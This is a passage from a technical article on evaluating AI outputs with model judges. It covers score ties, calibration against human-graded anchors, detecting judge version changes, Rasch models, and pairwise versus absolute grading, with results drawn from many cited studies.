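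where each *Q* is the average quality of the answers chosen by the judge, at random or perfectly. Take four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection gets 0.90 and random selection averages 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score also averages 0.74, so its recovery is zero.

With four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. On 99% of the prompts, at least two answers shared the top score.

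Ties seem to account for much of the loss. When two scores differed, GPT-5 had the order right 67.6% of the time. If it had ordered the tied pairs equally well, recovery would have been about 70%, based on Landesberg's estimates of the accuracy needed for a given recovery. That is probably too high, because tied pairs are likely to be harder to order. But GPT-5 ordered most of them correctly when it saw both answers together, so it could often tell them apart.

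The result also varies with the judge and the answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67.2% when the test included deliberately unhelpful answers, which are easy to reject. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all the answers came from the same model, recovery was 2.2%. A team should therefore test a judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between in use.

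Expected scores can help here too. Girrbach and colleagues had 22 models answer 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the answers with a ranking by GPT-5 mini. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rank correlation was 0.30 with single scores and 0.45 with expected scores. For Qwen3 14B, again the exception, it fell from 0.40 to −0.15.

### Training on scores within a group

Some training methods rely on the same kind of comparison. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the push for answer *i* is

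*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's score, and *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If all eight answers in a group get an 8, every *r*ᵢ − *r̄* is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Near-ties can be worse than exact ties. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the 9 receives a push of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. If the 9 is a grading error, training favors that answer as strongly as if it were better. Expected scores prevent exact ties, but dividing by σ still magnifies small differences, whether or not they are real.

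*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) replaces separate scores with contests between answers to the same prompt and rewards each answer according to how well it does against the others. This should produce a signal even when a judge would have given every answer an 8. The paper reports a strong signal early in training without comparing every pair, and an advantage that grew after the second pass through the training data. Those results don't establish that breaking ties was the reason. The method also makes training harder to monitor. Each answer competes against answers that improve along with the model, so the average reward no longer shows whether the model is getting better.

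## Calibrating judges so that scores mean the same thing

Two judges can rank the same answers in the same order but give them different scores. If one judge gives three answers 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 8, 9 and 10, then with a pass mark of 8 all three fail under the first judge and pass under the second.

Calibration means checking a judge's scores against a fixed standard, usually human grades, and adjusting them so that a given score means the same thing on both scales. If one judge gave three answers 5, 6 and 7, another gave them 8, 9 and 10, and humans gave them 6, 7 and 8, a team could add 1 to the first judge's scores and subtract 2 from the second's. This adjustment wouldn't make either judge better at recognizing the better of two answers.

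### The essay audit

Sunkavalli's essay study shows that judges can differ greatly in severity yet rank essays about equally well. The 219-point difference in severity and the correlations with human scores of 0.47 to 0.56 came from the Brazilian part of a larger audit, in which the judges scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English three times each. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a finding.

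Trained human graders also differ in severity, but much less than model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the most lenient and most severe judges were 15–33% apart. The range tends to be wider among eleven judges than between two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. Large offsets aren't inevitable, though. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on an English writing test, reports a model whose overall severity matched a human expert's.

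Sunkavalli also split the variation in the Brazilian scores by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57%, and differences in the judges' severity for 17%. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and 8% from judges giving the same essay different scores on different runs. Subtracting each judge's offset removes the differences in severity but not the disagreements about particular essays. Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces only the variation between runs, so a severe judge's scores become more stable but are still too low.

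A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). Rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). Replacing the five Brazilian criteria with one overall score moved some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A correction made for one rubric may therefore not suit another.

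One of the pre-registered tests found no effect. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with human scores, then corrected each judge's severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029 on an agreement measure where 1 is perfect. Randomly shuffled corrections could produce swaps of up to about 0.107, so all sixteen may be due to chance. The test was too weak to rule out small real swaps. Because it ranked only judges, it also doesn't show whether severity affects the ranking of the models they grade.

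### Correcting scores with anchors

To calibrate a judge, a team needs anchors, which are answers that humans have already graded. The judge grades the anchors too, and the team uses the two sets of grades to work out a correction for new answers. Sunkavalli tried three corrections on the Brazilian essays and measured each judge's typical error on 400 other essays.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error (0–1000 scale) |
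|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Adjust the average and the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Percentile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. If 60% of the anchors got 500 or less from the judge and 60% got 620 or less from humans, a judge score of 500 becomes 620.

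Most of the benefit of adding a constant came from the first 10 anchors. The remaining error was large because the judges still disagreed with the human scores on individual essays, and because errors in the human scores are also counted as judge error.

That error matters when a score decides who passes. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adding a constant based on 100 anchors to its scores cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

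*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections on five datasets with 1–5 scales. The best overall was a form of percentile matching that updates after every anchor. It reduced the average error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised exact matches with human scores from about 42% to 55%. Percentile matching probably did worse on the Brazilian essays because their totals can take 26 values. On a 1–5 scale, the correction has only five values to learn, so 100 anchors give it many more examples of each.

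Calibration also nearly closed the gap in error between a small judge and a large one. Before calibration, the average error of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b was about 0.14 points higher than GPT-5's. Afterward, it was 0.02 points higher, averaged over the correction methods. Much of the original gap was therefore a difference in how the two models used the scale. But calibration widened GPT-5's lead over the even smaller Qwen3.5-2b, which often produced output that the software couldn't read.

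With 100 anchors, the error was typically about 9% above the lowest that a method ever reached, and with 200 it was 5–6% above. No method calibrated scores well on BiGGen-Bench, even with more anchors, which Subasic and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's separate rubric for each task. HealthBench's criteria also change from one conversation to the next, so a single correction may fit its scores poorly too.

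### What a correction can't recover

Calibration reduced the error in Subasic and colleagues' study but didn't improve the ranking of answers. The typical rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after. Most of the methods couldn't have improved the ranking, because they never reverse the order of two scores, even when the judge has ranked the two answers wrongly.

Calibration also can't separate answers that all received the top score. If human graders think model A's 10s deserve 9.0 on average and model B's deserve 8.2, a correction based on equal numbers of both would turn every 10 into 8.6, and the scores still wouldn't show the difference between A's best answers and B's.

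Percentile matching can also change which of two models has the higher average score, even though it keeps the individual answers in the same order. Converting probabilities to log-odds can do this too. Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, preserves the order of the averages.

To separate tied answers, a team needs information that the scores don't contain. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use the judge's probability for each possible score together with features of the answer, such as its length. Their model assumes that

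*Z*ᴶ = β*Z*ᴴ + γ*X*

where *Z*ᴴ is the answer's unobserved quality in the eyes of humans, *Z*ᴶ is the judge's equivalent, and *X* is a feature such as length. (With several features, each has its own γ.) The number β measures how strongly the judge responds to the quality that humans see, and γ measures how much the feature affects the judge beyond that. A team estimates both from a sample of human ratings and then solves for *Z*ᴴ:

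*Z*ᴴ = (*Z*ᴶ − γ*X*) / β

If a judge rewards length more than humans do, γ is positive and the correction lowers long answers relative to short ones. Two answers that both scored a 10 can then receive different corrected scores. Maia Polo and colleagues brought judges' ratings closer to human ones across six judges and two benchmarks, even without any features. However, the method can only correct for features that the team thinks to include.

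### When severity cancels

A team that only wants to know which of two models is better often doesn't need to calibrate the judge. If the same version of the judge grades both models with the same prompt and rubric, its severity cancels out of the difference between their scores, as long as it shifts both models' scores by the same amount and gives few scores at the ceiling or floor.

A judge's severity doesn't cancel out if different judges grade the two models. The 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe judges in the essay audit equals about 2 points on a 1–10 scale. Model A led model B by 0.15 in the invented test, so a gap that large between judges would far outweigh its lead.

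The same problem arises when a team grades model A in the spring and model B in the autumn, and the judge's developer has updated the judge in between. Even when a single judge grades both models, results based on a pass mark depend on how severe that judge is. If most of A's answers score just above the mark and most of B's just below it, a slightly more lenient judge would pass nearly all of both.

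### When the judge's version changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Brazilian essays. Four were updates within one model family, and the fifth paired one generation of Meta's Llama with the next.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
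| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

The correlation never fell, even when the average score dropped by 133 points, so a team that tracked only the correlation would have thought the judge had improved slightly. The direction of the change was also unpredictable, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next. Even the smallest change, 19 points, equals 0.17 on a 1–10 scale, which is more than A's lead over B.

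If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two tests, its pupils would have appeared to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version separately on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, though in any one case the correction could easily be off by 10 points.

To detect such changes, Sunkavalli proposes keeping a small set of essays and comparing the scores the old and new versions give them. Using the same essays keeps differences in their quality from affecting the comparison. With 20 essays and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, this check would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change required about 100 essays, and a team looking for a shift as small as A's lead would need a similar number.

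The team should also save the old version's scores. During the audit, the provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4, so the model never graded the English essays.

A correction isn't always enough after an update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models grade up to 348 machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

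- If only the level of the scores has moved, the team can calibrate. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and this was mostly a change of level.
- If the new version orders the proposals differently, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones. The team has to grade the old proposals again.
- If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it for that task. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the previous version.

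Mistral's scores collapsed, but its comments still differed between proposals, and it still listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version of the model could still tell good work from bad when it graded code. A judge that works on one task may therefore fail on another, so the anchors should come from the task being judged.

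Anchors should also resemble the answers the judge will normally score. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of anchors that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals. On ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11, which could be chance. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls on a suitable mix of anchors are enough to identify which kind of change has occurred.

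A company that monitors a product continuously may not know when the judge has changed, so a fall in the average score could mean either that the product has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two by regularly mixing anchors in with the new answers. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the scores the judge gives them must come from a change in the judge.

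A standard significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if a team runs it once when nothing has changed. Running it after every new score increases that chance, because each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. In Li's experiment, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that start with a stake of 1. Each time the judge re-grades an anchor, the stake is multiplied by

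1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*)

where *g* is the gap between the judge's score and the human grade, *g*₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a second one bets on leniency. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the team looks. (Running several bets at once requires a higher threshold.)

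The method was tested on two real changes to the judge. When the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The other change, a stricter grading prompt, lowered the product's scores enough to set off the product alarm as well. Li's rule waits for a fixed number of answers before attributing a change to the product, so that a change in the judge has time to show up in the anchors. With a wait of 300 answers, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

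### The many-facet Rasch model

So far, every judge has graded the same answers, so comparing averages is enough to find the severe ones. When judges grade different answers, a low average may mean a severe judge or poor answers. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two. It describes the odds that a rating is *k* rather than the level just below it:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the answer.
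- α is the severity of the judge.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on depth than on grammar.
- τₖ is the threshold for level *k*, or how hard it is to get from the level below up to *k*.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 2.0, the judge a severity of 0.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.3, and the step from 7 to 8 a threshold of 0.2. Subtracting the last three from the quality gives 1.0, so an 8 is *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 7. If the judge were more severe by 1.0, the result would be 0 and the two scores would be equally likely.

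The model can only do this if the judges' work overlaps. If one judge grades only model A's answers and another grades only model B's, we can't tell from the data whether A is better or its judge is more lenient. Having both judges grade some of the same answers solves the problem.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the model to compare language models with human raters of hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each social media comment, on topics from disrespect to calls for genocide. Higher ratings meant more hateful, so a severe rater was one reluctant to call a comment hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

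However, in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models had an especially low threshold for labeling a comment as hate speech, but generally a higher one for saying that it dehumanized people or called for violence. A team using a rubric with several criteria may therefore need a separate correction for each.

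The thresholds can also reveal levels that don't work, because they should rise from one level to the next. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, 3 is never the most likely rating, however good or bad the answer is. Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order for dehumanization, violence and genocide, even though the language models agreed well about violence. Merging adjacent levels can fix out-of-order thresholds.

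*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits the model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and, separately, to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small judges. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. Including only expert humans and the larger judges raised it to 0.69. The gaps between the ratings and the fitted model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between humans and judges, so the two groups had trouble with different cases. These gaps were unusually large on factual consistency for the judges and on coherence for the humans. A team with few human grades might therefore use them to check facts.

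The Rasch model assumes that the four terms explain everything the ratings of an answer have in common. Halo, in which one overall impression affects the scores on several criteria, violates this assumption. Sunkavalli first found that judges showed about as much halo as trained raters, or more, but a comparison on the same essays suggested that judges showed less, so the question remains open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six inexpensive judges.

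### When the human grades are flawed

Calibrating a judge to human grades also copies the humans' mistakes. If the graders were too lenient, the calibrated judge will be too. One response is to correct the human grades first.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) adjusted for differences between raters who had scored news summaries from 19 sources, including 17 model configurations and human writers. Fifteen people had rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Some were consistently lenient, others were severe, and one mostly used the middle of the scale. The researchers used a version of the Rasch model in which every rater has their own thresholds between scores. The basic model can't represent a rater who keeps to the middle levels, but this version can, by giving that rater widely spaced thresholds.

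In the raw averages, a model called T5 had the best summaries of any model, but after the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that severe raters had lowered some models' raw scores.

There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would have lowered every source's scores, and the effect should largely have canceled out when the sources were compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each source, and the resulting scales don't automatically share a zero point. They present the work as a proof of concept. It shows that correcting for rater effects can change a ranking, but not that the corrected ranking is better.

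Even when human graders make no mistakes, more than one grade can be reasonable. Suppose a team asks whether each of 100 medical replies is too technical, and for 30 of them either yes or no is defensible, depending on the patient. The human graders have to choose, and they answer no for all 30. One judge answers yes for those 30 and is right about the other 70, so it agrees with the humans 70% of the time. A second judge answers no for the 30 but gets 10 of the others wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. The team picks the second judge, although the first made no mistakes.

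*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking graders to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In the example, the first judge would then score 100% and the second 90%. Across 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual single-answer method performed up to 30% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

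Doubtful cases can distort calibration. If humans usually resolve them in the model's favor and the judge resolves them against it, the judge will look severe even if both apply the same standard to clear cases. A constant correction would then raise the scores of clear cases that the judge had already graded correctly. If the human graders mark both 7 and 8 as reasonable for an anchor, a team can accept either score from the judge and calibrate on the remaining differences.

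## Pairwise comparison against absolute grading

When a judge gives two answers the same score, a team can show it both answers and ask which is better. This avoids two of the problems with scores. The judge can't be lenient to both answers at once, because only the difference between them counts, and there is no top score for both of them to reach. But pairwise grading is only an improvement if three premises hold:

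- The judge can see smaller differences side by side than when it grades the answers separately.
- The answer it prefers is usually the better one.
- Its preferences over many pairs combine into one consistent order.

### Turning wins into a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a way to build a scale from comparisons. People find it easier to say which of two crimes is more serious than to put a number on either. Thurstone assumed that each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and that a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. Two items must then be far apart, relative to that variation, if people pick one over the other 95% of the time, and close together if they pick it 55% of the time.

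Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve, which makes the arithmetic simpler. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use it to rank search results. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θ is an item's strength, in units called logits. The items can be single answers or whole models. A team collects the judge's verdicts and then finds the strengths that best fit them.

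| Difference in strength | Stronger item wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The Elo ratings on many leaderboards use the same formula with different units (one logit is about 174 Elo points). The formula also resembles the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength replacing the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The judge's severity drops out because it applies equally to both answers. Adding 10 to every strength likewise changes none of the probabilities, so the strengths show how far apart the items are but not whether any of them is good.

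### Whether the judge sees finer differences

Landesberg's experiment supports this premise, since GPT-5 correctly ordered most of the pairs it had tied once it saw both answers together.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests on a larger scale whether a judge can tell strong models from weaker ones using only questions that all of them answered correctly. The researchers grouped models by release date into six-month periods. For each period, they selected the questions that the three strongest models of the previous period all got right. The judge saw only correct solutions to these easy questions, usually including the model's reasoning and tool use. The researchers then used its verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions.

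For absolute grading, the judge rated the capability of the model behind each solution from 1 to 10. For pairwise grading, it was given a solution from a new model and one from an older model, in both orders, and picked the more capable model. The researchers knew the older models' ability on the hard questions and used it to convert both the ratings and the comparisons into predictions.

Across 16 models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26 for pairwise grading and 1.01 for absolute grading. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one gave 1.37. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 units of ability for pairwise grading, 1.0 for absolute grading and 1.2 for that assumption.

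The advantage varied a good deal by subject and period:

| Subject and period | Assume the old average | Absolute | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, late 2025 | 2.65 | 2.03 | 0.17 |
| Coding, early 2026 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Cybersecurity, late 2025 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| Science, late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Science, early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
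| Mathematics, late 2025 | 2.23 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Pairwise grading was far better in coding and cybersecurity, the only subjects where it improved on the simple assumption by a statistically significant amount. In early 2026, absolute grading did slightly better in science and clearly better in mathematics, although each row covers only eight models. Coding and cybersecurity are the subjects where models work as agents, running commands and reacting to the results, which may give a judge more to compare.

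The setup also favored pairwise grading in two ways. For each solution, the judge made up to 16 comparisons (with seven or eight older models, in both orders) but gave only one absolute rating. That rating was also a whole number, although an expected score would often have broken ties. The extra verdicts can't fully explain pairwise grading's advantage, because judging more questions improved the predictions in some cases and not in others.

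In one example, a physics question asked for the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The small gpt-oss-20b recalled the answer as a standard result, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge gave both answers a 6 when it graded them separately. When it compared them side by side, it chose GLM-5.2 in both orders because of the derivation. It picked the right model, but missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 when it was 2. The judge had seen a difference that its scores didn't reflect, but it hadn't checked whether the longer solution was correct.

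The question also matters here, because the judge had to choose the more capable model rather than the better answer. A derivation can be good evidence of a capable model even if it is no use to someone who only wanted the answer.

*CriterAlign* (2026) studies a task closer to ordinary judging, predicting which of two pieces of code people will prefer. When a judge applied a rubric to each answer separately, accuracy was 47.5% to 49.6%, depending on how the criteria were weighted. Having a judge make a final comparison from the separate verdicts raised this only to 50.3%, perhaps because those verdicts had already lost the differences that mattered to people. When the judge compared the two answers on each criterion, accuracy was 61.8%. The pairwise version also used criteria written by a different method, so the format may not account for the whole gain. But a judge that used no separate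 criteria got 60.4%, so the rubric added little.

### The first reasoning models

The study of saturated benchmarks also includes a clear failure of pairwise comparison on reasoning models. The researchers repeated their test for early 2025, when developers released many such models, using judges and older models from late 2024. In mathematics, the pairwise error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underrated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

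Over all eight models, pairwise comparison had an error of 3.97, which was worse than both absolute grading (3.03) and assuming the old average (3.41).

The judge had rarely seen long reasoning full of false starts, so it may have treated it as a sign of a weak model. But hiding the reasoning only cut the error to 3.37, and that reduction could be chance. The judge's criteria for a capable model came from one generation of models and didn't fit the next. Averaging more comparisons can't fix this, because nearly all of them are biased in the same direction.

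Hiding the reasoning of newer models had the opposite effect. In science, for example, it raised the pairwise error from 0.27 to 0.94. Reasoning is hidden in many commercial models, so the researchers also judged six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding without their reasoning. Pairwise grading still beat the simple assumption for all six.

### Choosing a winner between near-equal answers

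A judge that must name a winner will name one whether or not the answers differ. Some prompts require a winner, including one in a 2026 paper on rubric rewards that is also called *Judging the Judges*. That prompt tells the judge to pick exactly one answer even if the two are similar, and its output format has no way to record a tie.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how stable pairwise choices are. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4. On a typical task, the two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

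The judges still picked winners, but their verdicts sometimes changed when a comparison was repeated. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task. On about three tasks in ten, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times. On eight of the 29 tasks, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one, and in the worst case 56% did, which is possible because the judge could also call a tie.

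The result of a single comparison is hard to reproduce even when the judge usually prefers the same answer. If a judge prefers one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two separate runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist. That is probably true of the unstable tasks, but it doesn't explain the stable ones. If the judge were guessing, its verdicts would split about evenly instead of favoring the same answer 50 times out of 50. Both answers scored close to the top of the scale, so the ceiling may have hidden differences that the comparisons revealed.

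The absolute scores also distinguished the answers to some extent. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the mean scores of two equally good answers would differ by only about 0.1 on average after 50 gradings each. The actual gaps were two to four times that. Yagubyan tested for a difference across all 29 tasks together, so the test would have missed differences that favored one model on some tasks and the other model on others.

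The study had no human verdicts against which to check whether the stable preferences were correct. Stability alone does not establish correctness, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would also be perfectly stable.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the instability. A single comparison matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 comparisons matched it 95% of the time. Minimizing the randomness in the judge's output cut minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither step corrects a wrong preference. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so even a stable preference may depend partly on the prompt's wording.

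These are two small judges from one developer, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Comparisons between a good answer and a poor one should be much more stable.

### Style that sways a comparison

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether features unrelated to quality affect one format more than the other. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers and noted which one a judge preferred. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same, including any errors. If the judge preferred the rewritten answer, the new style had changed the verdict.

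Averaged over four Llama and Qwen judges, this happened in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and about 9% of comparisons based on absolute scores. The three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges were no less prone to this than smaller ones.

In a second experiment, a script confirmed that both answers to a prompt followed all of its formatting instructions. The judge's only task was to grade how well they followed those instructions, so the right verdict was a tie, even though one answer had a more distracting style. Absolute scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, but pairwise verdicts tied only 2% to 7% of the time, although the judging prompt allowed ties and told the judge to ignore length.

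An insensitive score would also produce these results, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 is never swayed by flattery and always ties equally good answers. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. Absolute scores from the two larger judges still favored the answer that followed the instructions, whether or not the other answer sounded confident. Pairwise verdicts were also accurate when the style was plain, but they became much less accurate when the worse answer sounded confident, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. So absolute grading was sensitive enough to detect these faults and was less affected by a confident tone.

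Absolute grading suits formatting, because the judge can check each instruction without seeing another answer. When quality is a matter of degree, a second answer gives the judge something to compare against, and absolute scores may miss more differences. The MT-Bench result is also ambiguous, because the rewriting model may have improved some answers, and changing the verdict on those would be correct.

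Developers could exploit this weakness on a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models sound more confident, those models climbed considerably in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts and moved less in one based on absolute scores.

A side-by-side comparison draws the judge's attention to whatever differs between two answers. This helps when they differ in accuracy, but when they are equally accurate, the judge may decide based on tone and length.

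### Preferences that don't fit one order

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength, which is used to predict its results against every opponent. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual 60–40. A model's average win rate then depends on its opponents, so A would look good in a test against B and poor in a test against C.

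*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves in this way. Judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions and to 500 harder prompts from Arena-Hard on a scale from 1 to 5. They also compared the answers in pairs, in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The scores for a pair of answers conflicted with the direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and in 28.0% when GPT-4o was. These figures include pairs where the scores tied but the comparison had a winner, and pairs where the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. A 5-point scale produces many ties, so in some of these conflicts the comparison only made a finer distinction. The figures therefore don't show how often the judge gave one answer the higher score and then preferred the other.

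Wang and colleagues also looked for two kinds of inconsistency among three or more answers. In a circle, the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C. In a contradictory tie, it rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but A and C unequal. With Llama as the judge, 15.2% of five-answer sets contained at least one of these inconsistencies, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o.

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because each set of five answers contains ten groups of three. If the inconsistencies were spread evenly and independently, an inconsistency rate of 15.2% for sets of five would correspond to a rate of about 1.6% for groups of three.

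Most of the violations were contradictory ties, which can occur even when a judge's idea of quality is perfectly consistent. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 8.0, 8.3 and 8.6, and a judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, and correctly prefer the third to the first. Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, do more damage to a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. The rate, which includes ties between A and C, was 10.8% for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B.

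*TrustJudge* also proposes two fixes. For absolute grading, it uses an expected score on a longer scale. For pairwise grading, it adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders and takes the most likely verdict. In this made-up example, the judge leans toward whichever answer comes first:

| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
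| Sum | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The usual rule would record a tie because each answer won once, but A wins under the sum because the judge's preference for A was stronger than its preference for B.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the fixes cut conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%, and inconsistent sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4%. For GPT-4o, conflicts fell from 28.0% to 22.6%, and inconsistent sets from 24.3% to 6.0%.

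Much of the second improvement comes from having fewer ties, since a judge that never calls a tie can't produce a contradictory one. Accuracy is a better test. Agreement with human-checked reference verdicts rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. But every tie counted as wrong when the reference had a winner, so even breaking ties at random would have raised agreement. The evidence that the fixes make preferences more accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make them more consistent.

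The judges mostly date from 2024. One small reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, was inconsistent in 64% of sets of five, compared with 37% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Its narrow training may explain the gap more than reasoning does, and the result is weak evidence about current judges.

### Win rates have a ceiling too

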